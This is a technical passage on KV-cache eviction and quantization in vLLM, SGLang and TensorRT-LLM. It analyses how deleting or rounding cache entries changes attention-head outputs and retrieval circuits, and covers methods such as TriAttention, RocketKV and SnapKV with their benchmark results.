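Mao and colleagues present these obstacles to promote their own method, *TriAttention* (2026). It scores entries without attention weights, so it can run alongside FlashAttention. It relies on the queries in most heads pointing in nearly the same direction before rotation, whatever the text. Mao and colleagues measure this by dividing the length of the average query by the average length of a query, which gives 1 if all queries point the same way. In Qwen3-8B, about 90% of heads scored above 0.95. The method can therefore use an average query, computed in advance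 on sample text, in place of queries that the model has yet to produce.

Rotary embeddings split a vector into pairs of numbers and rotate pair $f$ at its own speed $\omega_f$. For a key $k$ at distance $\Delta$ from a future query, the main part of the score is

$$S(k, \Delta) = \sum_f \lVert \bar{q}_f \rVert \, \lVert k_f \rVert \cos(\omega_f \Delta + \phi_f),$$

where $\bar{q}_f$ is the average query's component in pair $f$ and $\phi_f$ is the angle between it and the key's component. A second term, based on vector lengths, matters mainly for heads whose queries vary more. TriAttention averages the score over 17 future distances, from 1 to 65,536 tokens. Every 128 generated tokens, it keeps the highest-scoring entries that fit the budget and deletes the rest.

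To free memory after eviction, the engine packs the remaining cache entries together until whole blocks are empty. It can shift every entry forward in order or move only the newest ones into the gaps. Moving only the newest entries requires less copying but leaves them out of order in memory, so the engine has to track each token's true position in the sequence.

Under grouped-query attention, TriAttention puts the scores of the query heads in a group on a common scale and uses each token's highest score instead of its average, so a high score from one head can be enough to keep a token that the other heads score low. But an average query is better at predicting the distances at which a head usually attends than the particular fact needed to answer a later question, so TriAttention could still evict the token a retrieval head needs.

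The main test gave Qwen3-8B eight attempts at each of the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME 2025, with up to 32K tokens per attempt. Every compression method was limited to 2,048 cache entries. R-KV, an earlier method for reasoning models, combines recent attention with a check for redundant tokens.

| Cache | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full attention | 40.8% |
| TriAttention | 32.9% |
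| SnapKV | 20.0% |
| R-KV | 17.5% |

With 3,072 entries, TriAttention matched the full cache's score and generated 2.5 times as many tokens per second. With 2,048, it clearly beat its rivals but still lost about a fifth of the correct answers. The full-cache score is oddly low. When Jégou and Jeblick ran the same model on the same 30 problems with the same length limit and temperature, it solved 18 to 21 of them (60% to 70%). Neither paper explains the difference, so the numbers are more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting how much accuracy a deployed model would lose.

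TriAttention solves the two obstacles, but the engines still don't include it by default. Its code is in its own repository, and vLLM's cache configuration has no setting for it. Jégou and Jeblick's KVzap also works without attention weights, using a small network to predict each cache entry's importance from the model's internal state. It leaves different heads with different numbers of entries, and Jégou and Jeblick did not test whether it saves memory in a working engine.

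### The exception: RocketKV in TensorRT-LLM

*Sparse Attention*, in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM documentation, describes *RocketKV* (2025), an optional method that permanently deletes prompt tokens. Its first stage is SnapKV, and NVIDIA's example limits each key-value head to 2,048 prompt tokens. In the second stage, the engine picks which of the remaining pages to read at each decode step, much as Quest does.

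TensorRT-LLM avoids both obstacles by evicting tokens all at once, after it finishes attention over the prompt. According to NVIDIA's *Sparse Attention in TensorRT LLM*, custom GPU programs calculate which tokens matter, and another program then rewrites the cache in place with only those tokens. The engine does not yet evict tokens during generation. NVIDIA lists that as future work and is exploring removing whole blocks as a compromise.

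RocketKV also interferes with cache reuse between requests, which Mao and colleagues don't discuss. Engines normally keep the cache of a finished request so that a later request with the same opening can reuse it. After eviction, the cache is specific to one request, and NVIDIA's example configuration turns reuse off. Losing reuse is a serious drawback for a chatbot or agent that repeatedly sends the same long history.

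Without cache reuse, the server must process the whole conversation again at every turn. This helps retrieval heads, because SnapKV then chooses which cache entries to keep with the newest question at the end of the prompt. The bad case in Ada-KV's experiments, in which the question arrives after compression, should therefore not occur between turns. The remaining risk is that a long answer needs a passage the question didn't point to, which SnapKV may have evicted.

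### Settings in the three engines

| Engine | Default precision of the cache | Optional precision | Eviction within a request | Reading only part of the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | The model's own, usually 16-bit; FP8 for a few models | FP8, several 4-bit formats, 3-bit | No setting in the cache configuration | In models trained for it |
| SGLang | 16-bit | FP8; 4-bit, experimental | None as of January 2026, according to Jégou and Jeblick | In models trained for it |
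| TensorRT-LLM | Taken from the model's configuration | FP8, 4-bit | RocketKV, optional, prompt tokens only | RocketKV and Skip Softmax, both optional; also in models trained for it |

The precision settings come from vLLM's configuration reference, SGLang's *Quantized KV Cache* and NVIDIA's *KV Cache System*. The information on TensorRT-LLM's optional formats comes from Mintlify's *KV Cache*, an unofficial copy of the TensorRT-LLM documentation. TensorRT-LLM reads the default from the model's configuration, so whoever publishes the weights can decide the cache precision if the operator doesn't set it.

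Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, are trained to read only part of the cache. A small indexer inside the model selects the tokens that each query attends to, while the cache keeps every token. DeepSeek-V4 also has compression trained into the model. SGLang's *HiSparse* uses this kind of selection to save GPU memory. It keeps the complete cache in the computer's main memory and only a small, frequently used part on the GPU, so nothing is permanently lost. Because the selection is part of the model, a research run includes it as long as the researcher's code runs the indexer.

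Skip Softmax works on models trained with ordinary attention. It skips the rest of the calculation for any block whose contribution falls below a threshold. The entries stay in the cache, but the method can alter a head's output during both prefill and decode, whereas SnapKV leaves outputs during prefill unchanged.

### Rounding to eight or four bits

FP8 is a family of eight-bit number formats. Storing the cache in FP8 takes half the space of BF16, the usual 16-bit format. The FP8 variant that SGLang recommends keeps three binary digits after the leading 1, so rounding can change a number by up to about 6%, compared with about 0.4% for BF16.

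*The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, explains that vLLM's FP8 option can round the queries as well as the stored keys and values, and compute attention in FP8, including during prefill. So, unlike with KIVI, an activation-patching experiment run in 16-bit precision doesn't exactly describe even the served model's prefill.

The difference can be large if the software has a fault. On NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, Kübler and colleagues found that FP8 cut accuracy on a 128K-token needle test from 91% to 13%. They traced the loss to the hardware summing the products of attention weights and values too imprecisely over long contexts. A more precise summation raised accuracy to 89% without changing the cache format. To tell whether the retrieval heads work on a server with an FP8 cache, one therefore also needs to know the engine version and the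 type of GPU.

With the repair, FP8 lowers scores only slightly on most tests. Llama-3.3-70B kept 97% to 98% of its overall score on a long-context retrieval test, and reasoning scores for two Qwen models fell by at most two points. Qwen3-30B with 16-bit weights did worst, keeping about 94% of its long-context score.

Four-bit caches are riskier than eight-bit ones. SGLang's developers tested four-bit caches on three models and found almost no loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On AIME 2025, however, GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 75% with a 16-bit cache to 35% with a four-bit one, and the much larger Qwen3-235B dropped from 77% to 60%. An eight-bit cache did not lower GPT-OSS-120B's score.

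vLLM's low-bit options include TurboQuant, which stores the cache in roughly three to four bits and restores it to 16 bits before computing attention. Kurtić, Goin and Marques, in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, found that the four-bit version usually cost one to four points of accuracy, and that the versions with three-bit keys lost up to 20 points on hard mathematics and coding. Every version was slower, at 66% to 80% of the 16-bit throughput. They advise operators to use FP8 if they want to quantize the cache and to stay with 16 bits if they have enough memory. Their description of FP8 as the "best default" is a recommendation. vLLM's actual default is still the model's own precision, except for models such as DeepSeek-V3.2, where it is FP8.

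Cache precision may also differ between layers. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* explains how to keep chosen layers at full precision, and the TurboQuant setup in Kurtić and colleagues' example does this for the first and last two layers. Heads in different layers of the same served model can therefore read caches of different precision.

### Prefix eviction and sliding windows

In server logs, "cache eviction" usually means removing stored keys and values from finished requests, so logs may show frequent evictions even if no attention head has lost any context. vLLM and TensorRT-LLM both keep these caches by default so that a new request with the same opening, or prefix, can skip that part of prefill. When TensorRT-LLM runs short of space, it removes the blocks with the lowest priority, starting with the least recently used. If a later request needs them, the server runs prefill on the text again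 and gets the same keys and values, apart from tiny numerical differences.

Removing prefixes from the cache slows the server. AMD tested 32 simultaneous clients, each with a 32K-token prefix. With an FP8 cache, memory filled up, only 5.3% of lookups succeeded, and the typical wait for the first token was 13.9 seconds. A cache of about four bits held more prefixes, which raised the success rate to 67.7% and cut the wait to 0.89 seconds. Removing prefixes took no information from the heads in this test, but the four-bit cache does affect what they read.

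Sliding-window layers also look like eviction. In such a layer, each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. GPT-OSS-20B has layers with a window of 128 tokens, and three out of four layers in Gemma-4-E2B have a window of 512. The server deletes entries that fall out of the window, as StreamingLLM does, but the model was trained with that window, and no later query in that layer could have read them. A research run that implements the model correctly has the same limit, so a head in one of these layers can't be a long-distance retrieval head in either setting.

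Imposing an attention window on a model trained without one would be a different case. TensorRT-LLM may allow this, since it has a window-size setting for each layer, but NVIDIA has deprecated the companion setting for sink tokens, which StreamingLLM depends on.

### What closed-model providers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic publish how their APIs reuse prompt prefixes. OpenAI caches prefixes automatically for prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. It normally keeps the cache for five to ten minutes and at most an hour, or up to 24 hours with an extended option. Anthropic lets customers mark the part of a prompt to cache and choose whether to keep it for five minutes or one hour.

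These terms concern the harmless kind of eviction. They don't specify whether the companies round the stored keys and values or delete tokens while a model is answering, so they aren't evidence either way. Outsiders can't examine these models' attention heads, so the companies' own interpretability teams have to check that their research runs match what customers use.

### Which threats are common

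Documentation lists the available options and the default settings, but not how many operators change those defaults, so any ranking of methods by actual use is partly a guess.

Under default settings, most open-weight models with ordinary attention keep every token at 16-bit precision, so their heads read the same cache as they would in a research run. The most likely change is to an FP8 cache, which takes one setting to enable and doubles the number of tokens that fit in memory. vLLM's own contributors support it. Four-bit caches, Skip Softmax and RocketKV are also available, but they suit fewer operators because they reduce accuracy, speed or prefix reuse. H2O, PyramidKV, Ada-KV, two-bit KIVI and TriAttention remain mostly in papers and separate code repositories, while SnapKV has reached a production engine as part of RocketKV. On present evidence, a served model is much more likely to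 store the tokens a retrieval head needs at reduced precision than to delete them.

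## Calculating how a compressed cache changes a head's output

Given a head's attention weights from a research run, one can calculate how deleting or rounding some of the head's cache entries changes its output. The calculation is exact for one head at one step but becomes approximate once errors pass from layer to layer.

### Splitting the output in two

Take one head at one step, with scaled scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$. Let $K$ be the set of tokens the server kept and $D$ the set it deleted, and add up the exponentials over each set:

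$$Z_K = \sum_{j \in K} e^{s_j}, \qquad Z_D = \sum_{j \in D} e^{s_j}.$$

The missed mass $b$ is the share of the head's full-cache attention that falls on deleted entries, $b = Z_D / (Z_K + Z_D)$. Each set also has its own weighted average of values:

$$o_K = \frac{1}{Z_K}\sum_{j \in K} e^{s_j} v_j, \qquad o_D = \frac{1}{Z_D}\sum_{j \in D} e^{s_j} v_j.$$

The head's full-cache output $o$ is then exactly a mixture of the two, as Kang and Yoo (2026), in *When to Evict, Not What to Keep*, also write it:

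$$o = (1-b)\, o_K + b\, o_D.$$

With the compressed cache, the head can compute only $o_K$. The softmax divides by the sum over the entries that are present, so every surviving weight grows by the same factor, $1/(1-b)$, and the weights again add up to one. The output changes by

$$o_K - o = b\,(o_K - o_D).$$

The change in the head's output therefore depends on how much attention the deleted tokens would have received and on how much their average value differs from that of the kept tokens. If the two averages are equal, deletion doesn't change the output, however large $b$ is.

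In practice the two averages differ a lot. *MomentKV* (Li, Li and Lan, 2026) found that they were almost at right angles in Llama-3-8B, so an average missed mass below 8% produced output errors of over 20%. If the two averages were at right angles and equally long, a missed mass of 8% would change the output by only about 12%. For the change to reach 20%, the deleted average must be a little more than twice as long as the kept one. The kept average is probably shorter because much of its weight is on a sink token, whose value is usually tiny.

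A server can't store the lost part in advance as a fixed correction, because the deleted tokens' attention weights depend on a query that doesn't exist yet (Zhan, Chen and Shang, 2026, *ResKV*).

For a single deleted token $j$ with weight $\alpha_j$, both *DropKV* (2026) and Go and Park derive an equivalent form:

$$o_K - o = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - v_j).$$

This form is useful under grouped-query attention, where one deletion affects every query head in the group but each head has its own $\alpha_j$. If one head gives the token an attention weight of 0.30 and the other three give it 0.01, the fraction is 0.43 for the first head and 0.01 for each of the others.

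These calculations hold the query, keys and values fixed, as does the version in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (Hwang, Jang and colleagues, 2026). That paper maps each head's change through $W_O$ and adds the results to get the change in the residual stream. This is exact for the lowest layer with missing entries. Heads in higher layers then receive a slightly different residual stream and form different queries, which the paper treats as approximation error. StreamingLLM also renumbers positions, which changes the scores of the tokens it keeps, so the split covers only part of its effect.

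### One head with a sink and a needed token

Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on a sink token, 0.30 on the token it needs to copy and 0.10 on everything else.

| Cache | Sink | Needed token | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Needed token deleted | 0.857 | – | 0.143 |
| Sink deleted | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Deleting the needed token leaves the sink with $0.60/0.70 = 0.857$ of the attention and the rest of the context with $0.10/0.70 = 0.143$. The head no longer retrieves anything. Most of the freed attention goes to the sink because each remaining token gains in proportion to the attention it already had. Kang and Yoo found a correlation of 0.97 between the gain and the earlier attention in real runs. A token gets no extra share for having a key similar to the deleted one, so the head doesn't automatically switch to a paraphrase of the fact elsewhere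 in the text.

The sink's value vector is close to zero in many models, so the head's output falls from roughly $0.30\,v_{\text{needed}} + 0.10\,v_{\text{else}}$ to $0.143\,v_{\text{else}}$. For this request, the deletion has nearly the same effect as a knockout.

Deleting the sink has the opposite effect. The missed mass is twice as large, 0.60 instead of 0.30, but the needed token's weight rises to $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$, and the output keeps its direction while growing 2.5 times as long. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, explain why. If the sink's value is zero, the head's output equals

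$$o = (1 - \alpha_{\text{sink}}) \times (\text{average over the other tokens}),$$

which makes the sink a volume control. Without it, every head runs at full volume. A head with 0.60 on the sink overshoots by a factor of 2.5, but one with 0.95 on the sink, which was almost idle, overshoots by a factor of 20. This fits the collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw when they dropped the first tokens, which they put down to the loss of a large part of the softmax denominator.

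Treating a sink as having no content is a simplification. According to *Contribution Weights* (2026), sink values are small but point systematically against the values of other tokens, so deleting a sink would change the output's direction as well as its length. Fu and colleagues report that setting the first token's value to zero barely reduces performance. The two results are compatible, since a head's output can change direction without the model doing noticeably worse. Neither experiment is the same as eviction. Zeroing the value leaves the sink's weight in the softmax denominator, so the sink still scales down the other tokens' contributions.

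GPT-OSS avoids the problem because its sink is a learned number in the softmax denominator rather than a token in the cache, so no policy can evict it.

The example also shows that a head's retrieval score can improve while its output becomes less accurate. The score counts a hit only if the head attends most to the token the model copies. With the full cache, this head attends most to the sink, so it scores a miss even though it supplies the needed token's value. Deleting the sink turns the miss into a hit but makes the head's output 2.5 times too large.

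### Rounding keys and values

Quantization removes no tokens, but it changes both the weights and the values. If primes mark the rounded versions, the change in output splits exactly into two sums, a decomposition that *Read What Matters* (2026) also uses:

$$o' - o = \sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)\, v_j \; + \; \sum_j \alpha'_j\, (v'_j - v_j).$$

The first sum comes from errors in the keys and the second from errors in the values.

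A key error matters only through the token's score, also called its logit. If rounding shifts one token's logit by $\delta$, its weight becomes

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha\, e^{\delta}}{1 - \alpha + \alpha\, e^{\delta}}.$$

If the needed token has weight 0.30, shifting its logit by +0.5 raises the weight to 0.41, and shifting it by −0.5 lowers the weight to 0.21. *Read What Matters* proves that the change in the weight vector can be at most half as long as the change in the logit vector. The actual change here is 0.15, which is within the limit of 0.25.

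Even in the bad case, the head keeps two thirds of its weight on the right token, whereas deletion leaves none there. Heads that attend almost entirely to one token are even less affected. A weight of 0.99 drops only to 0.984 when the token's logit falls by 0.5. Key errors most affect heads that divide their attention between a few strong candidates.

Some key errors don't change the attention weights. *HeadQ* (Ruiz Williams, 2026) shows that an error at right angles to the query leaves the score unchanged, and that an error shared by every key cancels in the softmax. The size of a key error is therefore a poor predictor of damage to the attention weights. In Mistral 7B, its rank correlation with that damage was 0.376, compared with 0.997 for an error measure based on the scores. The score-based measure also did better in the other five models. It was weakest in Pythia-160M, where rounding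 sometimes changed which token ranked first.

Small errors can cause such a swap. In the example, the sink's logit exceeds the needed token's by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If rounding raises the needed token's logit by 0.4 and lowers the sink's by 0.3, the needed token gets the largest weight, 0.45, but the head's contribution grows only by half.

An error in a token's cached value reaches the head's output in proportion to the token's attention weight. An error in the needed token's value arrives at 30% of its size, and an error in a token with weight 0.01 arrives at 1%. The combined error from many tokens depends on whether their errors point the same way. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, independent errors mostly cancel and leave a tenth of one token's error in the output, while identical errors leave all of it. The matrix $W_O$ then shrinks some of these errors more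 than others, as *Output-Aware Rotation for INT2 KV-Cache Quantization* (2026) notes, so two heads with equally inaccurate caches can disturb the residual stream by different amounts.

### An induction circuit after eviction

The split covers one head at a time. An induction circuit uses two heads in different layers, and the timing of eviction determines which of them it can impair. Suppose a prompt contains the sequence A B C, the server evicts cache entries at the end of prefill, as SnapKV does, and the model later has to repeat A B C in its answer.

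1. *Prefill, lower layer.* At C, the previous-token head reads the entry for B and writes "B came just before" into C's residual stream. The cache is still complete.
2. *Prefill, higher layer.* The model computes C's key from that stream, so the key contains the information about B.
3. *End of prefill.* The model predicts the first answer token from the full cache. The server then deletes entries.
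4. *Decode.* The model writes A and then B. At B, the induction head forms a query for a token that followed B. If C's entry in this layer survived, the head attends to it and copies C. If not, its attention goes to whatever is left, probably a sink.

The previous-token head has already processed the prompt by the time the server deletes anything, so deleting B's entry in the lower layer doesn't remove the information about B from C's key. During decode, that head needs only the entry one step back, which every method discussed here keeps. This simplified circuit therefore depends on whether the cache keeps C's entry in the induction head's layer and key-value group. An attention map from a research run shows both links, from C back to B and from the later B back to C, but only the second still needs the cache after prefill.

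Eviction at the end of prefill leaves the first answer token unchanged, so a circuit test that looks only at that token will pass at any budget. The second token is the first that eviction can change. Kang and Yoo had the model generate the second token from the full cache as well, then evicted using either SnapKV's scores or the attention from those first answer steps. Averaged over five models and three small budgets, each version scored 44.2 on LongBench, compared with 35.3 for ordinary SnapKV and 44.3 for the full cache. Kang and Yoo suggest that the first few tokens determine the direction of the rest of the answer.

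Rounding can start earlier: with vLLM's FP8 attention, the first head already reads slightly altered keys and values in step 1.

### Short prompts, and copies that survive

If the prompt and the answer together fit within the budget, the server deletes nothing, $b$ is zero, and every head gives exactly its full-cache output. Much of the circuits literature uses prompts short enough to fit. A typical test sentence, "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", is fewer than 20 tokens long, while NVIDIA's example for RocketKV allows 2,048 prompt tokens per key-value head. Findings on such prompts hold without further experiment if users send the same short prompts, but they may not hold when the same sentence comes at the end of a conversation that exceeds the budget.

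The exemption also requires a fixed budget, because some methods delete a set proportion of the cache, however small the cache is. Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, deleted up to 90% of entries, including on biographies only 32 words long. Even with a fixed budget, a server can still round a short prompt's cache entries.

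When the server deletes a token's entry, later tokens that stay in the cache can still hold some of its information, just as C's key kept the information about B. During prefill, heads copy information from earlier tokens into the residual streams of later ones, and the later tokens' keys and values in higher layers are computed from those streams.

*KV-Repurpose* (2026) put a user's name in front of a passage, ran the model, and kept only the passage's cache entries. The model could still sometimes give the name when asked. *KV-Repurpose* therefore leaves personal information out of the prompt whenever it builds a cache for reuse.

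How much survives this way is hard to predict. In the window test by Xiao and colleagues, the surviving entries carried too little for the model to answer. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues prove that a model can't use evidence in the text once no head has a path to it, but their proof assumes that the model hasn't already copied the evidence elsewhere. They think little such copying happens under extreme compression, because hallucinations rose with the share of answer tokens that every head had lost. This is compatible with *KV-Repurpose*, which kept the whole passage after the name, whereas a server that deletes 90% of the cache removes most of the copies along with the original.

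When a copy of a token preserves the model's answer, the head-level finding may still not hold. The head that used to read the original token may now read something else, or a different head may read the copy.

### How far redundancy protects a finding

A model may have several routes from a fact to the answer. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues give a bound for this case. If there are at least $k$ routes that share no head, and each survives independently with probability at least $p$, then

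$$\Pr(\text{at least one route survives}) \ge 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

| Chance that a given route survives | 1 route | 2 routes | 6 routes | 22 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 47% | 90% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 74% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A model with enough independent routes to a fact could lose most of its cache and still retrieve the fact, which would help explain why compression often does little harm until it becomes extreme. But $p$ can differ from the share of entries the server keeps, because a policy that selects entries by the attention they receive will keep a retrieval head's target more often than chance if the question is already in the prompt, and perhaps less often if it isn't.

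The weak point is the assumption that heads lose entries independently. Grouped-query attention violates this assumption because query heads that share a key-value head lose an entry together. Eight query heads in two groups of four therefore provide only two independent routes. With $p = 50\%$, the chance that at least one route survives is 75%, not the 99.6% that eight independent routes would give.

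Separate key-value heads also tend to choose the same tokens. Roy, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Coverage-Driven KV Cache Eviction for Efficient and Improved Inference of LLM* that SnapKV's scores favoured the end of the prompt across heads and layers. In one multiple-choice question, the correct answer was the first of four options, and few layers kept it. If all heads always chose the same tokens, the probability that at least one of $k$ routes survives would be $p$, whatever $k$ was. If they chose the same tokens half the time and chose independently otherwise, the probability for six routes with $p = 50\%$ would be about 74%, compared with 98% if they always chose independently.

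Random eviction removes this correlation, so Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Random Attention* to test what the routes can do. They planted a fact such as "Let zq = 4729" in reasoning traces for Qwen3-4B and controlled which of the model's eight key-value heads kept it. They applied ordinary random eviction to the rest of the trace.

| Key-value heads that kept the fact | Fact retrieved |
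|---|---|
| Best single head | 3% |
| Second-best single head | 1% |
| Those two together | 60% |
| Three | 83% |
| All eight | 99% |

If the two best heads were separate routes, each able to deliver the fact alone, at least one would succeed about 4% of the time ($1 - 0.97 \times 0.99$). The pair succeeded 60% of the time, so the heads combine partial information. This undermines the bound for a different reason than correlation does, because one surviving route is rarely enough. Suppose a model needs two of three routes and each survives with probability 25%. At least one route survives 58% of the time, but at least two survive just 16% of the time.

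Repetition in the text also provides redundancy. If the needed token in the earlier example appeared twice, with 0.15 of the attention on each copy, deleting one would leave 0.18 on the other, and the head would still retrieve it, but more weakly. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models restate what they are working on so often that, on a set of mathematics problems, it made almost no difference whether the heads deleted the same random tokens or different ones. However, after 57 rounds of random eviction, the model never reproduced a passcode that had been stated only once. Every head can lose the entry in each round, so $p$ shrinks as the answer gets longer.

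### Counting routes in Pythia and Qwen2.5

The bound is useful only with a rough estimate of $k$. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, knocked out heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance on a task. This count is a reasonable stand-in for $k$, because the largest number of routes that share no head equals the smallest number of heads whose removal cuts every route. The estimate is rough because the procedure may not find the smallest set and stops at an 80% loss.

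Venkatesh compared Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The recall figures below are for facts that all models in a family had learned.

| Model | Naming the recipient ("John gave a mango to …") | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
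| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in very few heads. Part of the contrast with Pythia comes from how heads are counted. In Qwen2.5, knocking out one "head" disables a shared key-value head and the six or seven query heads that use it. Six knockouts in the 7B model could therefore disable up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 in the larger Pythia. This makes the comparison misleading for interpretability researchers studying how many heads take part, but key-value heads are the right unit for studying the cache because the server frees entries by key-value head.

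The results in the table are somewhat doubtful. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important heads for naming the recipient and for factual recall belong to the same key-value head in the first layer, and removing it may disrupt how the model processes any text. Venkatesh's control knockouts were in other layers, so they don't rule this out. The paper also gives two different counts for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one and eight. The induction results are more convincing because the heads are mostly in the middle layers and the task requires reading from the context. Even for induction, though, the two model families differ in training data and method as well as in attention design, as Venkatesh acknowledges.

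If we take the induction counts at face value and assume that routes survive independently, a 10% survival rate per route would give Qwen2.5 a 19% to 47% chance of keeping at least one route, and the two larger Pythia models a 90% to 95% chance. Those figures compare the models at the same share of entries deleted, but an operator cares about memory. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 key-value heads and Qwen2.5-7B has 112, so with equal head dimensions a token takes up about nine times as much cache in Pythia. The memory that holds 10% of Pythia's entries would hold about 91% of Qwen's. At a 91% survival rate, at least one of six routes is practically certain to survive, while at 10% Pythia would still lose all 28 of its routes about once in 20 cases.

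## Measurements of full-cache heads during generation

To measure how much attention a head would lose, researchers let a model write its answer with a full cache and record where each head attends at every step. They then calculate how much of that attention falls on entries a compression method would have deleted. Because nothing is deleted during the run, every method can be judged on the same answer and queries, but the recordings can't show what happens once deletions start to change the text.

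### How much attention SnapKV would miss

Kang and Yoo took this measurement for SnapKV on Llama-3.1-8B, with a budget of 128 entries per head:

1. Run the model with a full cache and save each head's queries and keys.
2. Apply SnapKV's rule at the end of the prompt and note which entries it would keep: the last 8 prompt tokens and 120 earlier ones.
3. For each query in the answer, compute the head's attention over the full cache and add up the weights on the entries SnapKV would have deleted.

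The sum, called the missed mass, averaged 16.7% over all examples, layers and heads. The median was 9.4%, but in a tenth of cases it was 43% or more. A missed mass of 9.4% increases the surviving weights by a factor of 1.10, and a missed mass of 43% increases them by a factor of 1.75.

These figures pool all heads, so it's not possible to tell from them whether the heads that lose the most have a known function. The effect of a given missed mass also depends on how the head distributes its attention. A head that puts 90% of its attention on a sink and 9% on the token it needs to copy can lose everything useful it reads when the missed mass is 9%, but the same loss has little effect on a head that spreads its attention over hundreds of similar tokens. Checking a head-level finding would require the missed mass for that head on the tokens the finding is about.

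An ideal selection rule that knew the answer's attention in advance would have cut the missed mass by 31.8%, to about 11%. So roughly two thirds of the loss comes from the small budget, and the rest from SnapKV's choice of entries. Moving budget between heads could lower the missed mass by 8.0%, compared with 2.7% for moving it between layers, which suggests that the budget needed varies more between heads within a layer than between layers.

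### Attention and task scores

Kang and Yoo tested whether missed mass is a good measure of damage by repairing SnapKV's attention in several ways and checking whether LongBench scores improved. They wrote their own simple versions of published repair methods.

| Change to SnapKV | Effect on attention | Change in LongBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Add one entry per head that stands in for the deleted tokens | Restores 8.4% of the missed mass | −0.03 |
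| Add eight such entries | Restores 35.7% of the missed mass | −0.48 |
| Blend deleted values into the kept ones | Lowers the error in the head's output by 11% | −0.21 |
| Raise the weights of kept tokens | Closes 57% of the gap in the softmax denominator, on a log scale | +0.02 |
| Select tokens without pooling | Lowers the missed mass by 11.5% | −1.73 |
| Delete the same entries one step later | No change after the delay | +4.11 |

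Changes of up to half a point count as no effect, so by that standard none of the first four repairs helped. A stand-in entry can receive the right amount of attention, but its value is an average over many tokens, so a head can't copy an exact string such as a phone number from it.

Without pooling, the cache covered more of the answer's attention, but the kept tokens came in runs averaging 1.8 tokens instead of 10.4, and scores fell by 1.73. This fits the reason Li, Huang and colleagues gave for pooling, which is that induction heads need the rest of a passage to copy it. The size of the drop is uncertain because it comes from only 150 examples in three tasks.

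Kang and Yoo also found only a weak correlation, about 0.2, between missed mass and the points SnapKV lost across LongBench's 16 tasks. They used a log version of the missed mass, computed for each task from the last queries of the prompt. Scores fell by 7 points on the task with the highest missed mass and by 13 on a question-answering task with less.

Attention is a much better predictor at the level of a single head. Like Quest, *RefineKV* keeps the whole cache and chooses what to read for each query. It divides the cache into clusters of 32 tokens and stores an average key and value for each cluster. At each step, it reads the exact entries only where the averages would be too inaccurate. On Llama-3.1-8B with 128K-token prompts, the rank correlation between a cluster's estimated share of attention and the error from using its average was 0.975.

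Even so, attention alone was a poor basis for choosing clusters. A cluster can receive little attention on average and still contain the one token that matters. With the same number of tokens read exactly, *RefineKV* scored 70.3 on RULER when it also considered how much the scores varied within a cluster and 59.4 when it used only attention, compared with 73.4 for the full cache.

A head's attention therefore predicts well how far its own output will move, but predicts poorly how much worse the model's answers will get. The error still has to pass through the later layers, where *RefineKV* does not trace it, and other heads may carry the same information. For a head-level finding, missed mass is evidence about whether the head's attention stays the same, but it doesn't establish whether the head's causal effect does.

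### Waiting one step before deleting

The last row of the table shows results for the delay described earlier, which Kang and Yoo call draft-guided eviction. The server waits for the second answer token, then keeps the same prompt entries as ordinary SnapKV. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 42.2 to 46.3, about the same as the 46.2 it scored with the full cache. On GovReport, where the model summarises long government reports, its score rose from 22.3 to 32.4, compared with 33.8 with the full cache.

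If these results hold, two systems that delete the same entries and have the same missed mass at every later step of a recorded run can still differ by four points.

A one-step delay did not help on Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 39.8, slightly below the 40.5 of ordinary SnapKV. Extending the full-cache phase to 32 answer tokens recovered only about 70% of the loss. Kang and Yoo think the opening tokens shape the rest of the answer and that some models need more of them, but they inferred this from comparisons and did not test it directly.

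One StreamingLLM result is hard to explain that way. With its rule and a budget of 32, each head kept only a few tokens from the start and end of the prompt, plus the opening of the answer. After a one-step delay, the model still scored 31.7 on GovReport, where a typical summary is over 400 tokens long. The opening of a summary can't contain the facts in the rest of it. Perhaps the entries for the first answer token store far more of the report than expected, or the deletion didn't fully take effect in the code. Asking the model for an unrelated fact after the deletion would help distinguish these explanations.

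Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, found a smaller benefit. They also wait until the model has generated some output, then use that output to choose which cache entries to keep. On GovReport, Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.0 with this method, 28.6 with SnapKV and 35.2 with an uncompressed cache, so waiting recovered about a fifth of the loss. SnapKV lost less in their tests than in Kang and Yoo's, so there was less to recover.

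Xu and colleagues recovered about 70% of the loss on average across LongBench. But a short answer may end before any compression, so long summaries are the better test. Waiting seems to help, but it's unclear whether a single step is enough. The argument against using missed mass to predict scores doesn't depend on this, because the repairs that restored attention also failed to raise scores.

### One query needs little of the cache, but different queries need different parts

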